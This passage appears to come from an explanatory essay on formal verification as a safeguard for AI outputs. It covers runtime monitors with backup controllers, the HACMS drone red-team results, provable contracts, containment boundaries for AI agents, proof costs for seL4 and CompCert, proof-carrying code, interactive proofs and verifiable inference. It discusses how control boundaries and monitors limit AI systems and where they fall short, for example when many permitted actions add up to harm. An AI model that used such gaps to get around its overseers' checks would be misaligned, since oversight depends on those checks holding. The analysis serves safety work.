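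People have to verify the monitor, the backup and the model of the plant, but not the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. However, the operator has to run the monitor's checks at every step. Ammann lists systems with a main controller, monitor and backup among those that the ARIA programme aims to certify.

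*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance, because its monitor also checks the backup's plan. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

It is hard to know from which states the backup can recover. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can compute this region in advance, but the methods generally do not scale to complex plants with many variables, and the region they find may be much smaller than the true one, so the main controller loses options that were safe. Simulating the backup at every step avoids this computation, but takes time while the plant is running. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*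 (2026) still treats this trade-off as the main constraint on the switching rule. Verification effort therefore depends on the plant and no longer on the controller, and it would rise again if an AI system designed more complicated plants.

The design also relies on the monitor and the backup running correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share a computer with the main controller, a fault in the main controller could overwrite their memory or use up their computing time. The physical guarantee then also requires a proof that the monitor and backup are isolated from the main controller.

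### What HACMS proved, and what attackers could still do

The best-known attempt to combine these properties on real vehicles is DARPA's HACMS programme, which Fisher and colleagues describe as having three 18-month phases. The aircraft team worked first on a small commercial quadcopter, then applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. Before this work began, a red team of professional attackers had six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

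In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that exclude memory errors by design. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that

- the software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks,
- the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and
- every authentic, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

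The quadcopter's developers derived properties of the whole system from contracts between its parts. The red team had another six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in by radio. The redesign sacrificed some functionality, and at this stage the quadcopter could do only about 80% of the original's navigation by GPS waypoints.

The second phase tested isolation. The researchers split one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions on top of seL4, a kernel whose proof of full correctness had taken years of expert work. One partition held the verified code that communicates with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. The red team received full administrator rights in the Linux partition and attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera program but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter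 had a similar design and also passed. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

Isolation would not have helped if the attackers had controlled a program that was supposed to steer. For this case, the third phase added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides all other commands when the vehicle is about to leave a defined area. In the final demonstration, neither a maintenance worker who loaded malware nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave its zone.

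The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and left physical attacks out of scope. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter, and the Linux partition remained as vulnerable as any other Linux system. Six weeks of failed attacks are evidence that the system can resist attacks outside the proofs, but they don't guarantee it. HACMS did show that a proof about a fraction of the software can protect a vehicle from the rest, whatever it is, including code from an AI system.

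### Whether such properties are enough to prevent a catastrophe

Some researchers hope that proofs of this kind could also prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. An AI system can cause physical harm only through something outside itself, such as a machine, a network or a person. There are far fewer machines that could help kill large numbers of people than there are AI outputs. If each of these machines had a proven limit on what it could do, nobody would need to understand or predict the AI systems that send it commands.

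Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose secure hardware that carries out an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. Such devices, which they call provable contracts, could control drones, robots, computer chips or machines that synthesise chemicals. They would start with the key components of the most dangerous systems and eventually want a worldwide standard under which computers run only code that proves its own compliance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the more modest claim that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components.

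For AI agents that act through software, *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary through which the agents' actions reach the outside world. The proof holds for any AI model inside, even one with harmful goals, but only if every external effect passes through the boundary. The property must also be a statement about the actions and the state of the system, such as "no payment above £1,000 without approval". Such a statement can be trivially true. If the formal model contains no payments, for example, the proof succeeds but provides no protection.

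The first objection to relying on such limits is that many permitted acts can add up to harm, as with the daily licence at the waterworks. Suppose a million car chargers each come with a proof that they never draw more than 7 kilowatts. If an AI system managing them switches them all on in the same minute, demand can jump by 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A limit on the total would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it, and some component has to track every charger. One operator could install such a component, but this would be much harder if the chargers belonged to competing firms in several countries.

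There is some evidence of this problem in today's agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in real products, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, which tested agents that carry out transactions, a monitor intercepted most individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably complete the task safely. This is a single study, although two newer benchmarks show the same pattern.

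Another objection is that some catastrophes might not pass through any machine that people could limit. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work for which institutions now depend on them. This could happen even if no AI system were hostile. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces workers until many of them cannot afford basic necessities. Every firm might act legally and every system might meet its specification, so it is hard to say which component should have refused which action.

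People still disagree about how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of these scenarios and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But persuasion raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A proof can easily limit how many messages the proposer sends to the waterworks operators each day, but not what the messages persuade them to do.

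Dalrymple and colleagues would catch cumulative effects and side effects by having the world model cover every relevant future effect, but this again requires the effort of building detailed models. They also concede that technical solutions are not sufficient unless the whole world adopts them. Ammann now considers a timely international consensus on verified gatekeepers less likely than ARIA did in 2024, and the programme has shifted its aim to making society more resilient. Zac Hatfield-Dodds generally welcomes formally verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

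Proven limits seem most promising where harm can only happen through a few machines and a wide safety margin is acceptable, as with a helicopter that must stay in its zone. They are much weaker against harm that builds up across many owners or works through people's decisions. The effort they require depends less on how capable the AI is than on how many kinds of machine people connect it to.

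## Estimating the cost of a proof from past projects

The most demanding properties, such as full functional correctness, require a proof about the code itself. People wrote these proofs by hand before AI systems could help much. The records from two of these projects, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, are good enough to show how the work grows with program size.

### Working in a proof assistant

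A proof assistant keeps track of a proof state, which *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. The engineer types a command, called a tactic, and the assistant either replaces the current goal with simpler ones or rejects the command. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

Take the waterworks goal "if no tank is above level 8, no tank is above level 8 after the next step". The engineer would proceed roughly as follows:

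1. Pick an arbitrary tank and split the goal into two cases, level 7 or lower and level 8.
2. In the lower case, supply the fact that at most one unit flows in. An arithmetic tactic then closes the goal.
3. In the case of level 8, supply the fact that the valve is open. This depends on the controller's code, so the engineer states it as a separate lemma and proves it by working through the program.

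The limit of one unit also needs a lemma about the previous tank's valve. The argument took a few sentences on paper because readers fill in such facts themselves, but a proof assistant requires a proof of each one.

Engineers can postpone a goal, which in Isabelle means writing "sorry" in place of the missing proof. According to seL4's project history, the team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. But the number of gaps does not indicate how much work is left. Donaldson writes that a minor lemma may need extra machinery, which the engineer must then carry through every theorem that depends on the lemma.

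Large proofs also create delays and extra work that small ones don't. Bourke, Daum and colleagues, in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, describe the seL4 project's proof collection when it had about 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas written by people. Isabelle needed 8 hours to check it all. An engineer who improved a basic definition could wait hours to learn which later proofs had broken. People proved lemmas again because they couldn't find their colleagues' versions, and choosing a good name for a lemma could take longer than proving it.

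### Why the proof outgrows the code

Part of a proof's length comes from connecting several descriptions of the same program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) uses three. For the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready, or an idle one. The executable specification adds the method, a search through a list of queues from the highest priority down. The C code does the same search with pointers and machine words. The team proved that every step of the C code matches a step of the executable specification, and that every step of the executable specification matches one that the abstract specification allows. This is called a refinement proof, and it uses the same simulation argument that justified merging the tank levels.

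Invariants account for much more of the work. The priority queues record which programs are ready, but the kernel also stores this information elsewhere, so the team had to prove that the two copies always agree. Any other part of the kernel that writes to memory might corrupt a queue, so this proof has to cover the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of them complex, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof.

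The number of checks can therefore grow faster than the code. A program with 10 functions and 10 invariants needs 100 checks that a function preserves an invariant. If both numbers double, it needs 400. Isabelle does many of these checks automatically, but it was hard to prove that deleting an object and reusing its memory was safe, and the team added many of its invariants for this proof.

The engineers also need supporting theory. The seL4 team had to define the meaning of C programs mathematically and prove basic facts about arithmetic on 32-bit numbers before it could prove anything about its kernel.

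### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 165,000 lines of refinement proof, about 19 lines of proof for each line of code. The ratio rises to 22 if the count leaves out the 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof did not cover. With libraries and automatically generated proofs, the total was 200,000 lines. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort, including later proofs about security.

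| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to the C code | 3 |
| Integrity (programs cannot change data without permission) | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality (programs cannot learn data without permission) | 3.4 |
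| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

The first five rows add up to 22.7 person-years for a kernel with a proof of correctness, or $362 per line of code. The two refinement proofs took about 11 of those person-years. The team predicted that people who already had its tools could verify a similar new kernel with 6 person-years of proof work, which would bring the total, including development, to $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb was about $1,000 per line for a certificate that gives less assurance.

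Proving integrity took little work because the team had to prove it only for the abstract specification, and refinement carried the result over to the C code. The team estimates that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as much work. Confidentiality does not carry over so easily. If a specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, the code could choose based on a secret, and other programs could learn the secret by watching which one runs. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and then repair the existing proofs, which took 1.5 of the 3.4 years.

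CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that it took 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq) and about 3 person-years. About 6,000 of these lines are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the proof, or a little more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

The compiler was easier to divide up than the kernel. It works in 14 passes and uses eight intermediate languages. Leroy proved that each pass preserves the program's behavior, and it follows almost immediately that the whole compiler does too. Each pass takes between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of specification and proof, and all passes share another 10,000 lines of basic theory. For one hard step, assigning variables to the processor's registers, Leroy verified a simple checker that examines each result instead of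 verifying the algorithm itself.

The two projects used different proof assistants on different kinds of software, yet they progressed at about the same speed. The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of refinement proof per person-year, and Leroy's project produced 14,000 lines of Rocq per person-year, including the compiler. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years for a later version, or 12,500 lines per person-year. If this speed is typical, the effort a proof will take can be estimated from its expected length.

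### Proof length and the size of the statement

People often estimate the effort a proof will take by multiplying the lines of code by a fixed ratio. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of seL4, based on totals of 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, objects in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) that these totals include generated proofs and reusable libraries. Without them, the figures are 19 lines and about a quarter of a person-day.

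Heiser's more basic objection is that the ratio doesn't account for what is being proved. Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers. One could prove that its output has the right length and is in ascending order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy this. One could add that every number in the output occurs in the input, but the function might still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Full correctness also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases, but the statement and its proof get longer. Conversely, short and long sorting programs can all satisfy the same statement.

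Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, compared the size of formal statements with the size of their proofs across 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and the two largest software projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. They found a consistent quadratic relationship, so a statement twice as long tends to need a proof four times as long. Their earlier work had found that effort grows linearly with proof length, so the longer statement also takes about four times the effort.

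The relationship may be looser for a whole kernel, which is much larger than a lemma. The microkerneldude post lists the sizes of six verified systems, two of them anonymous. The last column of the table below shows what a quadratic rule, calibrated to match seL4, would predict from the length of each specification. People guided the proofs of the first three systems by hand, while automatic solvers did much of the proving for the others.

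| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | (165,000) |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 13,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 84,000 |
| Anonymous system 1 | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Anonymous system 2 | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 36,000 |

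The rule comes close for SeKVM but predicts only a seventh of CertiKOS's proof. A fixed ratio of proof to code does better for CertiKOS, predicting 126,000 lines, but overestimates SeKVM's proof by a factor of three. Three hand-proved systems are too few to choose between the rules. The line counts are also uncertain, since Ahn and colleagues give CertiKOS nearly 200,000 lines of proof, twice the number in the table.

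Automatic solvers seem to shorten proofs by a factor of about five, though Heiser does not claim the trend lines behind this figure are good predictors. He also thinks solvers can handle only fairly simple specifications, and that none will soon verify anything as complex as seL4.

### Two extrapolations to a million lines

Suppose an AI system writes a program of a million lines, about 115 times as long as seL4, and people want to prove it fully correct at the speed of the seL4 team. If the proof grows linearly with the code, they need 19 million lines of proof and about 1,260 person-years. If the proof grows quadratically and the specification grows in proportion to the code, they need 115², or about 13,200, times as much proof and effort as seL4, which is 2.2 billion lines and about 145,000 person-years.

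| Assumption | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 19 million | 1,260 |
| Quadratic growth, specification 115 times as long as seL4's | 2.2 billion | 145,000 |
| Quadratic growth, specification 10 times as long as seL4's | 16.5 million | 1,100 |
| Quadratic growth, 115 independent modules as large as seL4 | 19 million | 1,260 |

The linear estimate may be too high. If later proofs reuse the tools as the seL4 team expected, a proof like seL4's would take 6 person-years instead of 11, and the total would fall to about 690 person-years. At CompCert's rate, the total would be about 500. Most of the program may need only a weaker property, such as freedom from crashes, which automatic tools can often prove. If only 50,000 lines needed a proof of full correctness, that proof would take about 63 person-years at the original rate.

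But the linear estimate could also be too low, because the seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify. The verified version runs on one processor core, keeps interrupts mostly off and avoids some common C features. Klein and colleagues say that proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time are much harder. An ordinary program of a million lines would have many such parts, although an AI system could be told to write simpler code.

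The quadratic estimate depends mainly on the length of the specification, which would be 560,000 lines in the second row of the table. This is implausible for programs like compilers, whose specifications stay short. If the specification were only ten times as long as seL4's, the proof would be 100 times as long as seL4's, and the quadratic estimate would fall below the linear one.

Splitting a program into modules has a similar effect. If proving a specification of size S takes effort proportional to S², then proving k independent modules of size S/k takes effort proportional to k(S/k)² = S²/k. With 115 modules, the quadratic estimate falls to the linear one. The linear estimate therefore already assumes that the program splits into modules no larger than seL4 and that combining them takes no effort.

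Smaller modules should shorten the proof further. A thousand modules would need only 2.2 million lines of proof, about two for each line of code. But all six systems in the earlier table needed more than that, and the smallest, with 500 lines of code, needed ten lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser suspects that small proofs involve work that the quadratic rule leaves out. The specifications of the modules also add up to more than the specification of the whole, and somebody has to prove that the modules work together.

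Some programs cannot be divided at all. Heiser jokes that a microkernel is what remains after you take all the easy parts out of a kernel, and says that in seL4 almost everything is connected to everything else. The waterworks is at the other extreme, since each tank has a simple contract with its neighbours. A million-line program would probably contain both kinds of code, so the total effort could depend mostly on the size of its largest indivisible part. By the quadratic rule, an indivisible part of 100,000 lines with a proportionally large specification would take about 1,450 person-years, more than the whole program would take at the linear rate.

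### How long seL4's later proofs took

The seL4 team and its successors have kept extending the proofs since 2009. Proofcraft, a company founded in 2021, now does much of this work. Its chief executive, June Andronick, and chief scientist, Gerwin Klein, both worked on the original proof. Proofcraft (2026) announced two milestones that had taken a long time to reach.

In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality configuration, which lets programs of different importance share a processor and still meet their deadlines, as software in a car must. Proofcraft calls the configuration the largest new seL4 feature and says the proof took years. The proof covers RISC-V processors, and the company still has to adapt it to 64-bit Arm processors.

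In August 2026 Proofcraft completed the security proofs for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm by proving confidentiality. It had announced correctness on these processors almost 29 months earlier, in April 2024, and integrity in April 2025. The original team had proved all three properties for an older Arm design by 2012.

These dates measure calendar time. Proofcraft does not give the effort in person-years, and it did other work in the same period, including a proof for a more flexible way of scheduling programs. Still, even a team that knows the kernel and has the tools may need years to verify a new configuration.

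Kleppmann makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind. If there are 300, and AI systems don't write most of the proof, verifying a single million-line program would occupy all of them for more than four years under the linear estimate and almost five centuries under the quadratic one.

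## Having the AI system supply the proof

If only a few hundred people can write large proofs, the utility could leave writing them to whoever wants an output accepted. The proposer would deliver its controller with a proof of safety, and the utility would only run a checker. Computer scientists developed this arrangement in the 1990s for small programs from untrusted sources.

### Attaching a proof to a program

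Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, studied packet filters, small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a faulty program can corrupt everything else. Necula and Lee let the kernel accept a filter from anyone, provided that a proof came with it, and called the result proof-carrying code. It takes four steps:

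1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may never jump backwards, which ensures that it stops.
2. The filter's author runs a tool that goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and builds one logical formula. If the formula is true, every memory access obeys the policy.
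3. The author proves the formula, usually with an automatic prover, and attaches the proof.
4. The kernel builds the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

Step 4 prevents anyone from using a proof about a different program. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature offers much less assurance because it shows only who sent a program, and a trusted sender can still make mistakes.

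The table gives measurements for four filters and a routine that detects errors by using a loop to add up the numbers in a message header.

| Program | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.8 |
| Accept packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.1 |
| Accept packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.7 |
| Accept packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
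| Header check with a loop | 39 | 1,610 | 3.6 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. When the prover needed no help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as the kernel took to check it. The kernel checks a filter once and then runs it at full speed. The standard filters of the time checked every instruction as they ran and were about ten times slower. The new filters therefore saved as much time as the initial check took after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the test network.

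Checking took between 50 and 100 microseconds per instruction. At that rate, a program with a million instructions would take under two minutes, even on a 1996 computer. But these programs are tiny, and the proofs of larger ones may grow faster than the programs do. Even here, the loop needed an invariant that the prover could not find, so Necula and Lee wrote it by hand.

### Why nobody has to trust the proof's author

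A formal proof is a list of steps, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. Part of the proof for tank 4 might read:

1. Tank 4 is at level 8. (Assumption)
2. Its valve is open. (From line 1 and the controller's code)
3. At most one unit flows in. (World model)
4. One unit flows out. (From line 2 and the world model)
5. The new level is at most 8. (Arithmetic, from lines 1, 3 and 4)

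The checker confirms that each line of the proof applies its rule correctly. Suppose a proposer submits a controller that sometimes leaves the valve shut at level 8. The proof would need line 2, but no rule derives that line from this controller's code, so the checker rejects the proof there. The checker does the same work whether the proposer is careless, hostile or much more intelligent than the people who rely on the result.

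Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, so anyone who distrusted it could write another. Proof assistants use the same design. A small core program has to accept every step a tactic produces, so tactics can be as complicated as needed, and a bug in one wastes time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula says that the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy must still be trusted. The policy includes the axioms, which are facts that a proof may use without proving them. For example, "x + 1 is greater than x" holds for whole numbers but fails in a 16-bit flow counter, where 65,535 + 1 gives 0. A proposer that could add this axiom could prove false statements about the counter, and from one contradiction it could prove anything. But Necula and Lee's prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer gave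 it a new fact about arithmetic. The utility therefore has to choose the axioms itself or require a proof of each addition.

### An invariant as a certificate

For the waterworks, the certificate can be as short as "no level exceeds 8". The checker confirms that this holds at the start and survives every step, and also that no tank can overflow in the next step while it holds. It can do this tank by tank, without exploring joint states, so 20 tanks that each follow a different rule make at most 800 cases. (The proposer also has to prove that the code follows those rules.)

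A true statement can still fail as a certificate. With the slower valves, "no tank ever passes level 9" is true, but the checker rejects it on its own because it allows a tank at level 9 with its valve shut, which could then pass level 9. The plant never reaches that state, but the invariant has to mention the valve to rule it out. Finding such additions is the hard part, and this arrangement leaves it to the proposer.

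### When every certificate is long

Some safe systems probably have no short certificate, meaning one whose length grows only polynomially with the system's description. Deciding whether a compactly described plant is safe is PSPACE-complete, so every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into a safety problem. If every safe plant had a short certificate that was quick to check, the safety problem would be in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has such a certificate. NP and PSPACE would then be the same class. Nobody has proved that they differ, but nearly all complexity theorists expect that they do. If so, some true safety claims have only long proofs, whatever the format and however capable the AI system that looks for them.

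As a contrived example, suppose a controller works out whether the first player can force a win in some board game on a very large board, and permanently shuts all the valves if the answer is yes. The controller is safe exactly when the second player can always prevent that win. The obvious evidence of safety is a complete strategy for the second player, with a reply to everything the first player might do. If the first player has ten options in each of 20 moves, the strategy must cover 10^20 sequences of moves. Some games have a pattern that allows a much shorter argument, but others may not.

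As with other contrived controllers, a proposer can avoid the problem by choosing a design that is easy to prove safe.

Proofs can also grow long because of their format. Necula and Lee warn that their proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, mainly in long chains of "if" statements. Thirty in a row create 2^30 paths, about a billion, and a naive proof treats each path separately. Stating an invariant after each "if" splits the proof into 60 short pieces.

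The best-known huge proof in mathematics concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers where the squares of two add up to the square of the third, such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple has a single colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours that fits in one kilobyte, and a laptop can check it almost instantly. The proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. A SAT solver produced it in about two days on 800 processor cores, and just reading it at a gigabyte per second would take more than two days. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof with further computing.

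Proving a safety claim resembles the 7,825 case because the proposer must show that no violation exists among an enormous number of possibilities. If the proposer finds no invariant or other regularity to use, the proof may have to go through a vast number of cases, which makes checking it a large computation too.

### Questioning the prover

In the 1980s computer scientists found a way around long certificates. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover a series of questions, partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give the two standard requirements:

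- Completeness: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim.
- Soundness: no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with a probability above some small limit, however much computing power it has and even if it knows exactly how the verifier works.

If a cheat succeeds half the time, 20 independent repetitions reduce its chance to about one in a million.

A small example shows how a verifier can ask questions instead of doing a long calculation. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2xy add up to 8 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

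1. The prover adds up the two cases of y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 4x + 2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 8.
2. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 999, say 5, where 4x + 2 is 22. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 6 + 10y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 6 and 16, which add up to 22.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, where 6 + 10y is 36. It computes g(5, 3) itself, also gets 36, and accepts.

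A prover that claims a total of 9 has to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the thousand choices of x. If they disagree, the prover has to send another false formula in step 2, which again has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected, so its overall chance of success is at most 2 in 1,000. With 100 variables the sum has 2^100 terms, about 10^30, but the verifier needs only 100 such rounds.

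In 1992, Adi Shamir used a more elaborate protocol of this kind to prove that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, a result known as IP = PSPACE. In principle, a prover could therefore quickly convince the utility that a plant is safe even when the plant has no short certificate.

The obstacle is the amount of work the honest prover must do. With 100 variables, the prover needs sums over 2^99 cases to write down the first formula. Soundness has to hold against provers with unlimited power, but the utility's proposer has limited power. For the hardest PSPACE problems, every known method takes exponential time. For 20 tanks without a usable invariant, an honest prover would face something like the exhaustive check that takes 3 billion years. A proposer that had found an invariant could send it instead. So interactive proofs remove the limit on what a weak verifier can check, but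 the prover must still be able to do the work.

Interactive proofs are more useful when the prover can do a computation that the verifier wants to avoid repeating. In "doubly efficient" proofs, the honest prover's work is also feasible. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), machine learning research has so far mostly used such methods to prove that someone ran an evaluation correctly, and much less to prove statistical guarantees about the model.

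### Certificates that neural networks learn

An invariant shows that something bad never happens. To show that something good eventually happens, engineers use a ranking function, a number that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. If the feed closes and all valves stay open, one such function is the number of valves each remaining unit of water still has to pass, added up over all units. While any water is left, at least one unit passes a valve in each step, so the total falls by at least one. Ten tanks at level 8 start with a total of 440, so they are empty after at most 440 steps.

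A Lyapunov function does a similar job for continuous systems. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and shrinks steadily as the system moves. If a controller halves a tank's distance from level 5 every minute, the square of that distance works, since it falls to a quarter of its value every minute. For a complicated plant, such a function may be too hard to guess, so researchers train a neural network to act as one and then try to prove that its value falls everywhere in some region. If they find a state where it doesn't, they add that state to the training data and try again. Only the final check has to be trusted, not the network or its training. But that check is itself a neural-network verification problem, so it has the same size limits.

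The method has done well on computer hardware. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains small networks as ranking functions on random runs of a chip design, and a solver then checks whether they are valid for every run. For any time limit below five hours, it completed on average 60% more tasks than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, two academic model checkers, and 11% more than the leading commercial one. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 29%. These are good results for what the researchers call a straightforward implementation, since engineers have refined the competing tools for decades. The comparison covers only "eventually" properties. A follow-up, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), extends the approach to safety properties by having the network supply the invariant.

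### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues trained a language model to give a proof with each answer. They tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a short proof is the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

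They tried several ways of training a small model with 6.3 million parameters.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model almost always gave the correct answer, but how often it could prove that answer depended heavily on its training. For a gatekeeper that accepts only proven answers, this proof rate is the acceptance rate p. If attempts are independent, each accepted answer takes an average of about 1.7 attempts when p is 60.3% and 1.04 when p is 96.0%. In practice, attempts may not be independent, because a model may keep failing on the same question.

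This is a toy task, and people had to design its verifier by hand. Amit and colleagues point out that each verifier is specific to one kind of question, so a utility would need a new verifier for every kind of answer it wanted to accept.

Learning to write proofs also lowered the model's accuracy, from 99.8% to 98.6%. Researchers call this kind of loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator must keep the original answer, even if it is wrong. The verifier in prover-verifier games is usually another neural network, so the games can be used for questions that nobody can formalise. But a trained verifier is not guaranteed to reject every false proof, so a prover stronger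 than those it trained against might find false proofs that it accepts.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

Cryptographers use related methods to prove a different claim. A "proof of inference", as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes it, certifies that a given model produced a given output from a given input. FlashProve, which Anthropic built in 2026 with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, produces such proofs for large language models. These proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a company can keep its model's parameters secret.

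Help Net Security reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. The developers compared this with running the model normally on eight such processors and found an overhead of about 72 times per processor, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Before the first proof, the prover spends about 39 minutes processing the model's parameters. This processing is done once for roughly 16 million requests.

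A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, thousands of times the size of the text. Checking it takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads. This is longer than the prover takes, which is about 9 seconds at 110 tokens per second. But the checker runs on an ordinary processor and needs a 6.5 MB file instead of the model. To check a million such replies a day, a customer would need about 240 threads running continuously.

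A 72-fold overhead is too much for every reply, but a provider could prove a sample. If customers chose 1% of the replies at random after receiving them, the provider would need about 72% more computing power than without proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) explores methods that need less computation, because its authors worry that a hosting company might quietly replace an expensive model with a weaker one.

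FlashProve proves which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply is safe. If an approved model writes a controller that floods the town, FlashProve can still produce a correct proof that the approved model wrote it. The proofs help with safety indirectly, by letting an outside evaluator confirm that the model people use is the one that was tested, and by letting a customer detect whether someone has tampered with a reply on the server.

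### Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for having the AI system supply proofs assumes that checking an output takes much less work than producing it. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether this is true, mostly about informal work such as research or plans.

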